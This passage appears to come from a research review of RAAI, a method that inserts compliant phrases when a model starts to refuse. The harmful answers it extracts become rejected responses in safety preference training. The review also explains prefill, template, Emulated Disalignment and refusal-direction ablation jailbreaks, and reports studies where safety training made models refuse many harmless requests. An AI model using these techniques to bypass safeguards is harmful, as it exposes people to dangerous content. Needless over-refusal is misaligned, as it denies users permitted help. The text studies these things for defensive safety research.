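| Threshold | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 57 |
| 0.001 | 67 | 57 |
| 0.000001 | 60 | 64 |

The paper describes a threshold of 0.001 as consistently the best, but 0.01 gave identical results. This is plausible if the refusal probability jumps from almost nothing to a high value in one step, as it did in the paper's measurements. At 0.000001, the detector should fire almost immediately whatever the model is about to write, yet the average over the two judges is 62%, the same as for 0.001. The ablation therefore gives little reason to think that precise timing matters, at least for Llama.

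With a threshold of 0.05, the two judges put Llama's harmful rate at 33% and 29%, which does not fit the averaging formula. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average over 21 words cannot exceed 0.048, and the detector could never have fired. Without an attack, both judges put the harmful rate on these requests at zero. Either the experiments summed the probabilities, as in the pseudocode, or a separate rule that keeps the model from ending its answer was enough to produce harmful text. Anyone reproducing RAAI should decide whether to sum or average before copying the threshold.

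### Why pairs need a second check

An alarm means at most that the model was about to refuse. After the interruption, the model may comply, refuse in different words or write something harmless on the same topic. Chae and colleagues therefore run a judge such as StrongREJECT or Llama Guard on both responses in each pair, and keep the pair only if the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe.

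If the judge misses a harmful answer, the developer loses a usable pair, but if it calls a harmless answer harmful, training makes that answer less likely. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are harmful and the error rates are those in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. GPT-4 would keep about 52 harmful answers and 2 harmless ones. The keyword judge would also keep about 52 harmful answers, but with 21 harmless ones, so more than a quarter of the rejected responses would be harmless.

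In one of the published Mistral pairs, the prompt is a request for a US senator's home address. The rejected response withholds the address and explains how to find the senator's official contact details, much as the chosen response does. Because both refuse the harmful part, the pair resembles the pairs of two refusals that reduced refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

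Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They had built it from harmful and harmless requests. An aligned model mostly refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, so the two explanations were hard to separate.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token before the answer grouped by whether the model would refuse.

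They then added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No", even though the same push made the model refuse the request when the question was not added. Pushing along the refusal direction could therefore make the model refuse a request without treating it as harmful.

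*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found similar structure in five model families and used it to compare jailbreaks. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. Successful DAN prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, weakened both. PAIR's rewritten requests weakened the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still answered, so an active refusal signal does not guarantee a refusal.

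Signs of harm also appeared in the activations while the model was writing its answer, even when the activations for the prompt had shown none. For DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly during the answer, but too late to stop it. This is a reason to keep monitoring after the first word, although Chua and colleagues monitored activations, whereas RAAI uses only word probabilities.

Studies disagree on how useful a separate harmfulness signal is as an independent check on refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues used the signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it recognised 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Mishra and colleagues confirmed that the signal at the end of the request is mostly independent of the model's decision, but found it much less useful. Latent Guard caught 23% of their harmful reworded prompts, fewer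 than the models' own refusals did. A simple classifier based on the words in the request ranked harmfulness better than Latent Guard in all 15 models, and Llama Guard 3 also outperformed it in every model.

The activation-based detectors that outperformed the models' own refusals were all closely tied to the decision to refuse, and they often missed harmful requests when a persuasive framing led the model to answer. Some developers still treat refusal and harmfulness as the same signal. For instance, *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) uses the refusal direction to score how harmful a request is, so a jailbreak that suppresses refusal could also lower the score.

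RAAI's detector tracks only a coming refusal, which limits the requests that end up in the training data. If the model is willing to answer a harmful request, it supplies a harmful completion without any attack. But the chosen response is supposed to be the model's own original refusal, and here there is none, so the judge's check removes the pair. StrongREJECT rated 16.6% of Mistral's unattacked answers to held-out HH-RLHF prompts harmful, which suggests that about a sixth of the training requests, the ones on which Mistral most needs training, would drop out this way. A developer could add refusals written by another model, but this risks teaching Mistral to recognise the author, as in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o pairs.

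## Injecting a phrase to obtain harmful answers, June 2025

Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University designed RAAI so that the same model would write both the refusal and the rejected response. The detector only determines when the software inserts text into the model's answer, and that text causes the model to comply.

### Two interventions

RAAI leaves the request unchanged and works on the answer while the model is writing it.

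1. The model starts its answer as usual, and the software checks the probability of refusal words at each step.
2. When the detector fires, the software inserts a compliant phrase, one that agrees to help in the way a helpful answer might begin. It does this once per answer.
3. The model continues from the phrase. The words it wrote before the phrase stay in the text.
4. If the model tries to end its answer early, the software inserts a short continuation, which prompts it to write more.
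5. Generation stops at 300 tokens at the latest.

For the stop-sign question, the model might get as far as "I can" before the phrase is injected, then go on to compare saws. The phrase exploits the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described. The continuation is for cases where the model agrees to help but stops after a sentence or two with little content. Neither guarantees a harmful answer, because the model can still go back to refusing after the phrase.

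RAAI requires no training and no second model to write the answer, so generating a harmful answer takes little more computation than generating an ordinary one. But the software must be able to read token probabilities and insert text into the answer, which anyone running an open-weight model can do.

The result fits preference training well. Both responses answer the same plain request, and the same model wrote nearly all of both, which avoids the problem Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o's answers.

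### Templates

Chae and colleagues compared RAAI with three existing attacks. The oldest, GPTFuzzer, alters the prompt. For *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 77 handwritten templates, each of which describes a scenario or role and leaves a slot for the question. Their software picks a template, has ChatGPT rewrite it, tries the new version on the target model and keeps it if the answer is harmful. The attack needs no access to the target model beyond sending prompts.

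The template also shapes the answer, which explains the theatrical text that Chae and colleagues complained about. Sometimes the answer is theatrical but harmless. Yu and colleagues describe "partial refusals", in which a model told to play a hacker adopts the character but recommends ethical hacking. Such an answer would make a poor rejected response because it contains nothing harmful. Even a harmful answer was written in reply to the template and the question together, so if the developer trains on the question alone, the answer is one the model was already unlikely to give.

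Chae and colleagues used a weak version of GPTFuzzer that picks templates at random and skips the search. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an average of 0.96 of the 77 handwritten templates worked per question, so a random template had about a 1.2% chance of working. On Vicuna-7B, a model with much less safety training, the chance was 74%. The full search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Llama 2, even when it started from templates that had failed. Chae and colleagues' weak GPTFuzzer results on Llama are therefore poor evidence of how well the full method would have worked.

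### Reversing the effect of safety training

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, combine the predictions of an aligned model with those of an unaligned one, usually the base version of the same model. The software picks each token from a new distribution:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ED}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,\alpha}}$$

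The formula raises the probability of tokens that safety training made less likely, and α sets how strongly. It is based on the theory behind DPO, in which the log-ratio between an aligned model and its base version acts as a reward for safe text. Zhou and colleagues derive the formula as the result of training the base model to minimise that reward. Their derivation is for whole answers, so applying the formula token by token is an approximation.

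Chae and colleagues criticise this method for producing broken text, which the formula may explain. Suppose α is 1 and a sensible next word has a probability of 0.3 under the base model and 0.001 under the aligned one. Its score is 0.3² / 0.001 = 90. A stray symbol with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00000001 scores higher, at 100. With α at 0.2, the sensible word's score is more than 90 times the symbol's. Zhou and colleagues mostly used values of α well below 1. They found that raising α first increased the harmful rate and then lowered it, and that answers could become very brief when the aligned model was especially safe.

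The method requires access to both models' full token probabilities, and the models must share a vocabulary. Much of the harmful content also comes from the unaligned base model. On harmful requests from Anthropic's data, Llama Guard labelled 60.2% of the combined Llama 2 answers harmful, compared with 44.7% for the base model alone when it was instructed to be malicious. The aligned model reached 0.2% with the same kind of instruction. A developer who pairs these answers with the aligned model's refusals is therefore pairing text from two rather different sources.

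Still, Zhou and colleagues suggested in February 2024, more than a year before RAAI, that their attack could generate harmful data for safety training.

### Removing the refusal direction

Removing the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues is another way to generate harmful answers. The software subtracts the activations' component along this direction at every layer and token, or makes an equivalent one-time change to the model's parameters. The setup needs harmful and harmless requests but no harmful answers, so the shortage of such answers does not affect it.

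The edited model writes fluently and without an inserted phrase. Arditi and colleagues measured success rates of 79.2% for Qwen 7B and 22.6% for Llama 2 7B on 159 HarmBench requests. The Llama figure rose to 79.9% when they left out the model's standing safety instructions, which a developer generating data can also do. In the largest model of each family, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K scores changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics models refuse. None of the 13 models they tested came from Mistral.

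Chae and colleagues object that ablating the direction requires internal access and that the answers show little variety. Internal access is a serious obstacle for an outside attacker, but a developer about to fine-tune a model already has its parameters. The objection about variety is fairer, since Arditi and colleagues always took the most likely token, which gives one answer per request, but a developer could sample several. RAAI's answers also repeat set phrases. Ablation is therefore a stronger alternative to RAAI as a source of training data than the objections suggest.

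### How often RAAI succeeded

Chae and colleagues repeated their no-attack test, this time applying RAAI, with the same four benchmarks and four judges. The reported averages again do not match the individual results, so the table gives two percentages for each model: the reported average and a simple average of its sixteen results.

| Model | No attack, reported | No attack, simple average | RAAI, reported | RAAI, simple average |
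|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.15 | 1.14 | 61.04 | 68.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.69 | 4.62 | 58.50 | 65.60 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.76 | 31.32 | 59.68 | 66.16 |

Weighting might explain the mismatch. Either way, RAAI made Llama and Qwen usually give harmful answers, which they rarely did without an attack. At the reported rates, Llama would give about 1,220 harmful answers to 2,000 harmful requests with RAAI, compared with 43 without an attack.

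RAAI's advantage over other attacks is much less clear on Mistral. GPTFuzzer reached a reported 59.03%, only 0.65 points behind RAAI, or 3.8 points behind on the simple averages (62.39% against 66.16%). GPTFuzzer used randomly chosen templates, so its full search might well have beaten RAAI. RAAI is most useful for models that refuse reliably, which Mistral does not.

Chae and colleagues chose the phrases and the threshold by testing them on Llama with JailbreakBench, one of the four benchmarks, so Llama's result on that benchmark probably overstates the effect slightly. But with the same settings, Qwen and Mistral came within about three points of Llama's average, so tuning cannot account for much of the overall effect.

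The judges are a bigger source of uncertainty. Mu notes that every failed attack a judge mistakes for a success inflates the attack success rate. An answer that explicitly agrees to help may look more harmful than it is, especially to GPT-4o, which did not see the request. Chae and colleagues could have tested this by removing the inserted phrase before judging.

### Timing or length?

The simplest alternative to RAAI is fixed prefilling, which puts a compliant phrase at the start of every answer. Chae and colleagues found that RAAI did better and produced longer answers, averaging 245 tokens rather than 155.

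This comparison changes two things at once, because RAAI waits for a sign of refusal before inserting its phrase and also keeps the model from stopping early, while fixed prefilling does neither. Keeping the model from stopping most likely accounts for the extra length, since an average of 245 tokens under a limit of 300 suggests that many answers ended only because they hit the limit. Length can raise the harmful rate by itself. A model that agrees to help but stops after a vague introduction has not yet written anything harmful, but it may do so if made to write another 100 tokens.

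The threshold experiment comes closest to testing timing separately. On Llama, very early injection worked as well as injection at the threshold Chae and colleagues preferred. At the lowest threshold, RAAI resembles fixed prefilling, although it apparently still uses the continuation. The equal result therefore suggests that waiting adds little.

The harmful answers at the highest threshold may have come from the continuation alone, but only if the software averaged the word probabilities instead of summing them.

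So RAAI's advantage over prefilling probably comes more from the continuation than from the detector, at least for Llama. Timing might matter more for models such as Mistral, which often write a preamble before refusing. Testing fixed prefilling with the continuation, and RAAI without it, on all three models would be an easy way to settle the question. If the detector is unnecessary, developers also don't need a threshold or a word list for each model.

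### Why fluency matters

A model learns little in preference training from text that it would never write. In the earlier SimPO example, the refusal had an average log-likelihood of −0.8 per token and a fluent harmful answer had −0.5, which gave a loss of about 1.50. If the harmful answer is instead garbled and averages −4, the scaled scores are −2 for the refusal and −10 for the garbled answer. The difference is 8, or 7.5 after subtracting the margin, which gives a loss of about 0.0006. The pair then contributes almost nothing to training, even if a judge correctly labels the garbled answer harmful.

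Text that is readable but odd causes a different problem, because the model can learn to avoid the oddity instead of the harm. Wang and colleagues list features that models have picked up from preference data in this way, including length, formatting and stock apologies.

Chae and colleagues' main evidence that RAAI's answers are fluent comes from GPT-4o, which chose the better answer in each pair. But its instructions were to consider detail as well as fluency. RAAI's continuation makes answers longer, and longer answers usually contain more detail, so GPT-4o may have favored length. Cutting both answers to the same number of tokens and asking only about fluency would have been a better test of fluency.

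They also examined how RAAI's answers were distributed across the StrongREJECT scale. A high score is good evidence that an answer contains usable harmful content, but weaker evidence that it is fluent. The grading instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) require the judge to ignore irrelevant material and choose the higher rating when in doubt, so a misplaced phrase or broken sentence may not lower the score. The convincingness rating comes closest to measuring fluency, but the final score combines it with the specificity rating.

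### What the published samples look like

The samples in the paper are mostly readable, but readers can see where the phrase was inserted. In the Llama examples, it interrupts a sentence and leaves a fragment. Injecting the phrase at the first token would avoid this, and the threshold experiment suggests that it would not reduce the number of harmful answers.

Some answers also keep warnings about the law or safety while providing the harmful content. Yu and colleagues call this partial compliance and count it as a successful jailbreak, which is reasonable when measuring an attack but less suitable for training data. Training lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including its warnings, while raising the probability of the chosen refusal, which may contain very similar warnings. Razin and colleagues' analysis of similar responses suggests that such overlap can make the chosen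 refusal less likely, although the harmful content should make the two responses in most of these pairs quite different.

The inserted phrase is potentially the more serious flaw. It appears in the rejected responses, usually within the first few tokens, and an ordinary refusal would not normally contain it. A model can therefore tell the two responses apart by the phrase alone, regardless of harm. Suppose the phrase has 8 tokens and training lowers the log-likelihood of each by 15. The average over the answer's 245 tokens then falls by about 0.49. With β at 2.5, the gap between the two scores grows by 1.2, more than twice the margin Chae and colleagues used. The model may have learned mainly not to write that phrase, even though the loss falls.

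That lesson has some value because an attacker might prefill similar words, but it would do little against an attack that uses different ones. A developer could leave the phrase out of the loss, as Qi and colleagues did with harmful openings, so that only the text the model wrote itself counts as the rejected response. It would make sense to leave out the continuation too, since it can otherwise become a second marker later in the answer.

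## Fine-tuning on the generated pairs: safety and capability results

Chae and colleagues trained Alpaca and Mistral-7B-Instruct on pairs that still contained the inserted text. Both models gave far fewer harmful answers afterwards, and their scores on three general tests barely changed.

### From prompts to a trained model

The pipeline has five steps.

1. Take 2,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.
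2. Collect a model's ordinary refusal of each prompt as the chosen response.
3. Run RAAI on the same prompt and use the result as the rejected response.
4. Have a judge check both responses, and drop the pair unless the first is safe and the second harmful.
5. Train on the remaining pairs for two epochs (two passes through the data) with SimPO and QLoRA.

QLoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It stores the model's original parameters at low precision, leaves them fixed, and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For an original matrix W, the model ends up using

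$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000. The method therefore saves memory and also restricts how the model can change.

The paper does not state which model wrote the pairs for each trained model. Its sample pairs are labeled "Mistral" and "LLaMA 3", so Mistral probably wrote its own pairs and Llama wrote Alpaca's. That would make sense, because Alpaca has had too little safety training to produce many refusals.

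If so, the two experiments test different things. Mistral learned from its own refusals and jailbroken answers, as the method intends, while Alpaca would have learned from text by Llama, a safer model. Alpaca's pairs would still avoid the problem with GPT-4o's answers, since Llama wrote both halves, but Alpaca might never have written either response itself.

Chae and colleagues also do not report how many pairs passed the judge's check. RAAI's reported success rates suggest about 1,200 pairs at most, and fewer for Mistral, which does not always produce a refusal.

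### Harmful rates after training

The table gives average harmful rates in percent for the original models and copies trained on pairs from two attacks. Emulated Disalignment is Zhou and colleagues' method of combining an aligned model's predictions with those of an unaligned one. Brackets show the recalculated average where the printed one differs from the average of its four component results.

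| Model | Before training | RAAI pairs | Emulated Disalignment pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 37.14 (37.64) | 7.63 | 10.50 (11.00) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.35 | 16.88 | 41.20 (41.70) |

All three misprinted figures are half a point too low, so they barely affect the comparison. Fine-tuning on RAAI pairs cut Alpaca's rate of harmful responses by about 80% and Mistral's by about 52%.

Mistral still answered roughly one in six harmful requests after training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no extra training, answered a reported 2.15% of harmful requests in the attack experiments. The figures come from different evaluations, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap. A round of RAAI training made Mistral safer, but not nearly as safe as a model whose developer had invested more in refusals.

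These results depend on one judge, and judges can disagree about both the size and the direction of a change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored several Llama models during fine-tuning on Alpaca's instruction data, using one classifier for harmful content and another for compliance. For the 1-billion-parameter model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. The two classifiers agreed more for larger models. Alpaca's drop of 30 points probably does not depend on the choice of judge, but smaller differences between attacks might.

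### Why data from other attacks did worse

Chae and colleagues trained more copies on pairs from the rival attacks. If Llama did write Alpaca's pairs, then the more often an attack succeeded, the lower the harmful rate was after training on its data. RAAI succeeded most often and gave the best results on both models.

They take this as a sign of better data, but the amount of data could also explain it. If one attack succeeds on 60% of the 2,000 prompts and another on 20%, and the judge removes the failures, the first attack leaves 1,200 pairs and the second 400. Over two epochs, one model would then train on 2,400 examples and the other on 800. This would affect GPTFuzzer most, because Chae and colleagues ran it without its search. Training every copy on the same number of pairs, from prompts on which all the attacks succeeded, would separate the effect of quality from that of quantity.

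Emulated Disalignment made Mistral worse, raising its rate from 35% to about 41%. A shortage of pairs cannot explain this, since too few pairs would have left the rate near 35%. The chosen responses were presumably much the same refusals as in the RAAI data, so the harmful rejected responses must have caused the increase. This is the paper's best evidence that the rejected responses matter, although it mainly shows that bad ones can do damage.

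One possible cause is that the attack favours tokens that training made less likely, on the assumption that this training was mostly about safety. Mistral-7B-Instruct has had little safety training, so it may differ from its base version mainly in how well it follows instructions. Reversing that difference would produce text that ignores the request or drifts off topic. A model that learns to avoid such text could become more responsive to requests in general, including harmful ones. Another possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen refusals also lose probability. Choosing between these explanations would require the likelihoods and the share of broken answers, and the paper reports neither.

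Preference training can also reduce safety outside this kind of experiment. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the published stages of OLMo 3, an open model family. DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both main branches. In the instruction-following branch, the rate on a set of standard hazard prompts rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end of all training.

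### What the harmful answers added

Chae and colleagues did not test how much the harmful answers add to training on refusals alone, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to generate them. They could have tested this with almost no extra effort by fine-tuning Alpaca and Mistral on the same prompts and refusals, without the harmful answers as rejected responses.

The omission matters because refusals alone work well on plain requests. When *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added pairs of toxic prompts and refusals to ordinary fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, so fewer than 10% succeeded. Alpaca's 7.63% is in the same range. The models and tests differ, but refusal-only training might have achieved about the same result.

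Chae and colleagues also did not compare RAAI's pairs with human-labelled ones, although they present RAAI as a replacement for costly annotation. They could have tested this claim directly by training on HH-RLHF's human preferences between two answers to each of the same 2,000 prompts. RAAI might well have done better, since HH-RLHF's chosen responses worked poorly as text to imitate in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

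### Safety on plain requests and robustness to attacks

According to Chae and colleagues, training on RAAI data makes models more robust to harmful prompts. They tested the models only on plain harmful requests, so "robust" here means only that the models refuse more of them. They did not test the trained models against any attacks, including RAAI, prefilling and GCG.

Safety on plain requests does not reliably predict safety under attack. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of preference objectives, SimPO made a Mistral model safer on plain requests but less safe under PAIR attacks. Chae and colleagues used different training pairs, but they also applied SimPO to a closely related model, so the same thing could have happened to their RAAI-trained Mistral without anyone noticing.

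Chae and colleagues left Llama and Qwen out of the training experiment because both were already well aligned, which made testing the trained models against attacks less likely. The exclusion is reasonable for plain requests, since a model with a harmful response rate of 2% has almost no room to improve. But the method is meant for models like these, which hardly ever write harmful answers without an attack.

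Llama also had much room to improve under attack, because RAAI usually made it comply. A developer could train it on its own RAAI pairs, attack it again with RAAI, and then try attacks that share nothing with the training data, such as GCG and PAIR. If the harmful rate fell under RAAI but not under the others, the training would have protected the model only against RAAI. Qi and colleagues' recovery training is a fair standard, because it reduced the success rates of both prefilling and GCG.

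The HH-RLHF prompts also limit the result because they are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) used DPO on refusal data in 12 European languages and found that training only in English did not make models safe in the others, even for the same categories of harm. RAAI could in principle produce pairs in any language the model writes, but each language would need its own phrases and list of refusal words.

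### General ability

Chae and colleagues tested the trained models on MMLU, ARC and PROST. PROST has multiple-choice questions about how everyday objects behave, such as which of them would roll. No RAAI-trained model's score changed by more than 0.2 points on any of the three benchmarks. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions, that is a net change of at most 28 answers.

Safety fine-tuning often leaves capability scores stable, but not always. The multilingual DPO experiments also improved safety without lowering scores on a translated version of MMLU. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), however, fine-tuning a model to write psychologically informed refusals lowered its MMLU score by about 4 points, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose by 3. Because such training can lower scores, the RAAI result is evidence that the training did not erase much knowledge.

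An unchanged score on multiple-choice capability tests is weak evidence about anything other than the abilities they test. Software usually scores these tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, without requiring a written reply, so a model could keep its full score even if it refused every question in conversation. The questions also don't look like harmful requests, so they would seldom contain the words that make an overcautious model refuse.

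The model could also become less useful in open-ended conversation if it learns to prefer short answers. In most RAAI pairs, the chosen response is a short refusal and the rejected one is a long, detailed answer. Dividing by length keeps SimPO's loss from automatically favouring short text, but the model can still learn this preference from the pairs. A developer could check for this by comparing the length and quality of answers to ordinary requests before and after training, for example with AlpacaEval.

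### Over-refusal

The most important missing test is for over-refusal. Every prompt in the RAAI data is harmful and every chosen response is a refusal, so training does not penalise a model for refusing too much, and neither do the safety results. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) had the same problem in a control experiment that trained models on refusals. Its safety measures could not distinguish a model that had kept its judgement from one that had lost the ability to respond selectively.

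Gupta and colleagues found a large effect when they used LoRA, the technique QLoRA builds on, to train two Llama 3 models only on safe answers to harmful prompts. The larger model's refusal rate on plain harmless prompts that did not resemble jailbreaks rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%, and the smaller model's rose from 5.1% to between 44% and 55%. Control models trained on the same number of harmless prompts refused 4.7% and 4.1%, so the harmful training prompts caused the increase.

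The increase might be smaller with RAAI. Gupta and colleagues trained on disguised requests, which are harder to tell from harmless ones, and started from models that already refused readily, whereas Mistral and Alpaca initially refused too rarely. But *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also found that refusals of harmless but alarming prompts rose above 20% after training on more ordinary toxic prompts, with no loss of general ability. The 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench would have been enough for a first check of whether RAAI increases such refusals.

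An experiment from November 2026 shows that a general test can miss the problem completely. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to examine whether a request is harmful before answering. It scored the model's reasoning and answers for safety, and mixed in mathematics, coding and general questions to protect the model's abilities. The table compares the original model with two trained versions, with all figures in percentages. False refusals are averaged over three sets of harmless prompts, including XSTest. Safety is the average share of safe answers on two benchmarks, one of which was also tested under attack.

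| Version | False refusals | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| Safety training | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| Safety training with harmless look-alikes | 22.3 | 96.1 |

The second version's safety scores match those of the model that Sun and colleagues ran general tests on. That model's MMLU score rose from 48.6% before training to 50.4%, but it refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data halved these refusals and lowered safety by about 3 points.

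### The safety tax

Chae and colleagues also could not have observed a loss of long reasoning, because neither Alpaca nor Mistral reasons at length before answering. Models that do can lose much of this ability in safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned all the parameters of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, for five epochs on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour.

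They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each answer is the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a larger reasoning model wrote a long chain of reasoning for each request. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on a smaller model and added a version in which that model first reworded the training data.

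The table gives average accuracy on reasoning tests and the harmful rate on BeaverTails requests, both in percent. The two groups used different sets of reasoning tests, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful.

| Model and training data | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
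| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 55.1 | 1.2 |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 | 55.1 | 1.9 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers and halved the larger model's accuracy. On AIME, a competition with 30 mathematics problems, the model went from 12 correct answers to 4. It also lost 23 points on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, so a multiple-choice format does not by itself hide the damage. The damage appears when the model needs long working to find the answer.

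DirectRefusal probably lowers accuracy partly because its thousand examples all train the model on the same brief reasoning. SafeChain, which uses longer reasoning, reduced accuracy less but left the harmful rate at 30.8%. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing the harmful rate, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Xie and colleagues attribute the 39-point loss to differences between the training text and what the model would write itself. They had the model reword each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal, then trained it on the result. This recovered 30 of the 39 points. The model answered plain harmful requests almost as safely as it did after training on the original text, but its share of safe answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. Some of the benefit may come from variety, because rewording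 also replaces one fixed thought with many different ones.

Some of the measured drop in scores may not reflect worse reasoning. MMLU-Pro, one of the tests, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. After training on a third dataset, R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3%, so far below chance that it must have been refusing or giving missing or unreadable answers. Even before this training, the reasoning model scored only 28.7%, half as much as an ordinary model of the same size, perhaps because the test cut its reasoning off at 5,000 tokens.

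The explanation is encouraging for RAAI because the model writes its own training data. The refusals are text that Mistral would normally produce, and so is most of each rejected response. But Xie and colleagues studied training by imitation, whereas preference training also pushes the model away from the rejected text. Penalising a model's own fluent, detailed answers could damage its ability to write such answers about other subjects. Nobody has tested RAAI pairs on a reasoning model.

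### Is the tax unavoidable?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance. It cites earlier work in which training on human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other. Several results since Huang and colleagues' paper favour the view in *EvalSafetyGap*.

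The result closest to RAAI comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025). In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, they trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, once by updating all the parameters and once with LoRA. Full training made the models safer but lowered their scores in mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level, even at rank 1, where B is a single column and A a single row.

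They explain this with a simplified model in which both the old ability and the new safety behaviour are linear maps. Let r_s be the smallest rank that can express the safety behaviour and Θ the matrix for the old ability. If r is at least r_s, the error that LoRA adds to the old ability is at most about

$$C\cdot\frac{r-r_s}{d(\Theta)},\qquad d(\Theta)=\frac{\lVert\Theta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Theta\rVert_2^2}$$

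C is a constant, and d is the sum of all squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. If r is 3 higher than necessary, the bound is 19% of C when d is 15.5, but only 2.5% when d is 118.5. A complex ability such as reasoning should therefore survive a small, low-rank change, and refusal seems simple enough to need only such a change. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction largely controls refusal.

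Chae and colleagues' use of QLoRA may partly explain their stable scores, but the theory also predicts exceptions. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning, LoRA no longer balanced safety and performance well on simple language tasks. Mistral and Alpaca are also instruction-following models, though larger. If fine-tuning had harmed them in the same way, their MMLU and ARC scores would probably have shown some of the damage, so the flat scores are mildly reassuring.

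Other methods protect reasoning directly. Sun and colleagues compare the parameter change that would improve safety with the one that would improve reasoning. When the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

Here g_s and g_r are the gradients for safety and reasoning. If g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.5, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 1), which keeps the part that does not affect reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five general tests fell by only 0.7 points. The correction protects only abilities represented in g_r, as the rise in false refusals shows.

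*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports a minimal effect on mathematics. One of its checks counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which can hide a loss of reliability. Latif and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for helpful answers to harmless requests as well as for refusals. The model largely kept its mathematical accuracy, and training used only 30 prompts.

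They tested Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the parameters. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, although the last difference could be due to chance. A developer using RAAI on a reasoning model would therefore have to measure safety as well as accuracy with reasoning switched on.

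### Testing whether the phrase is a shortcut

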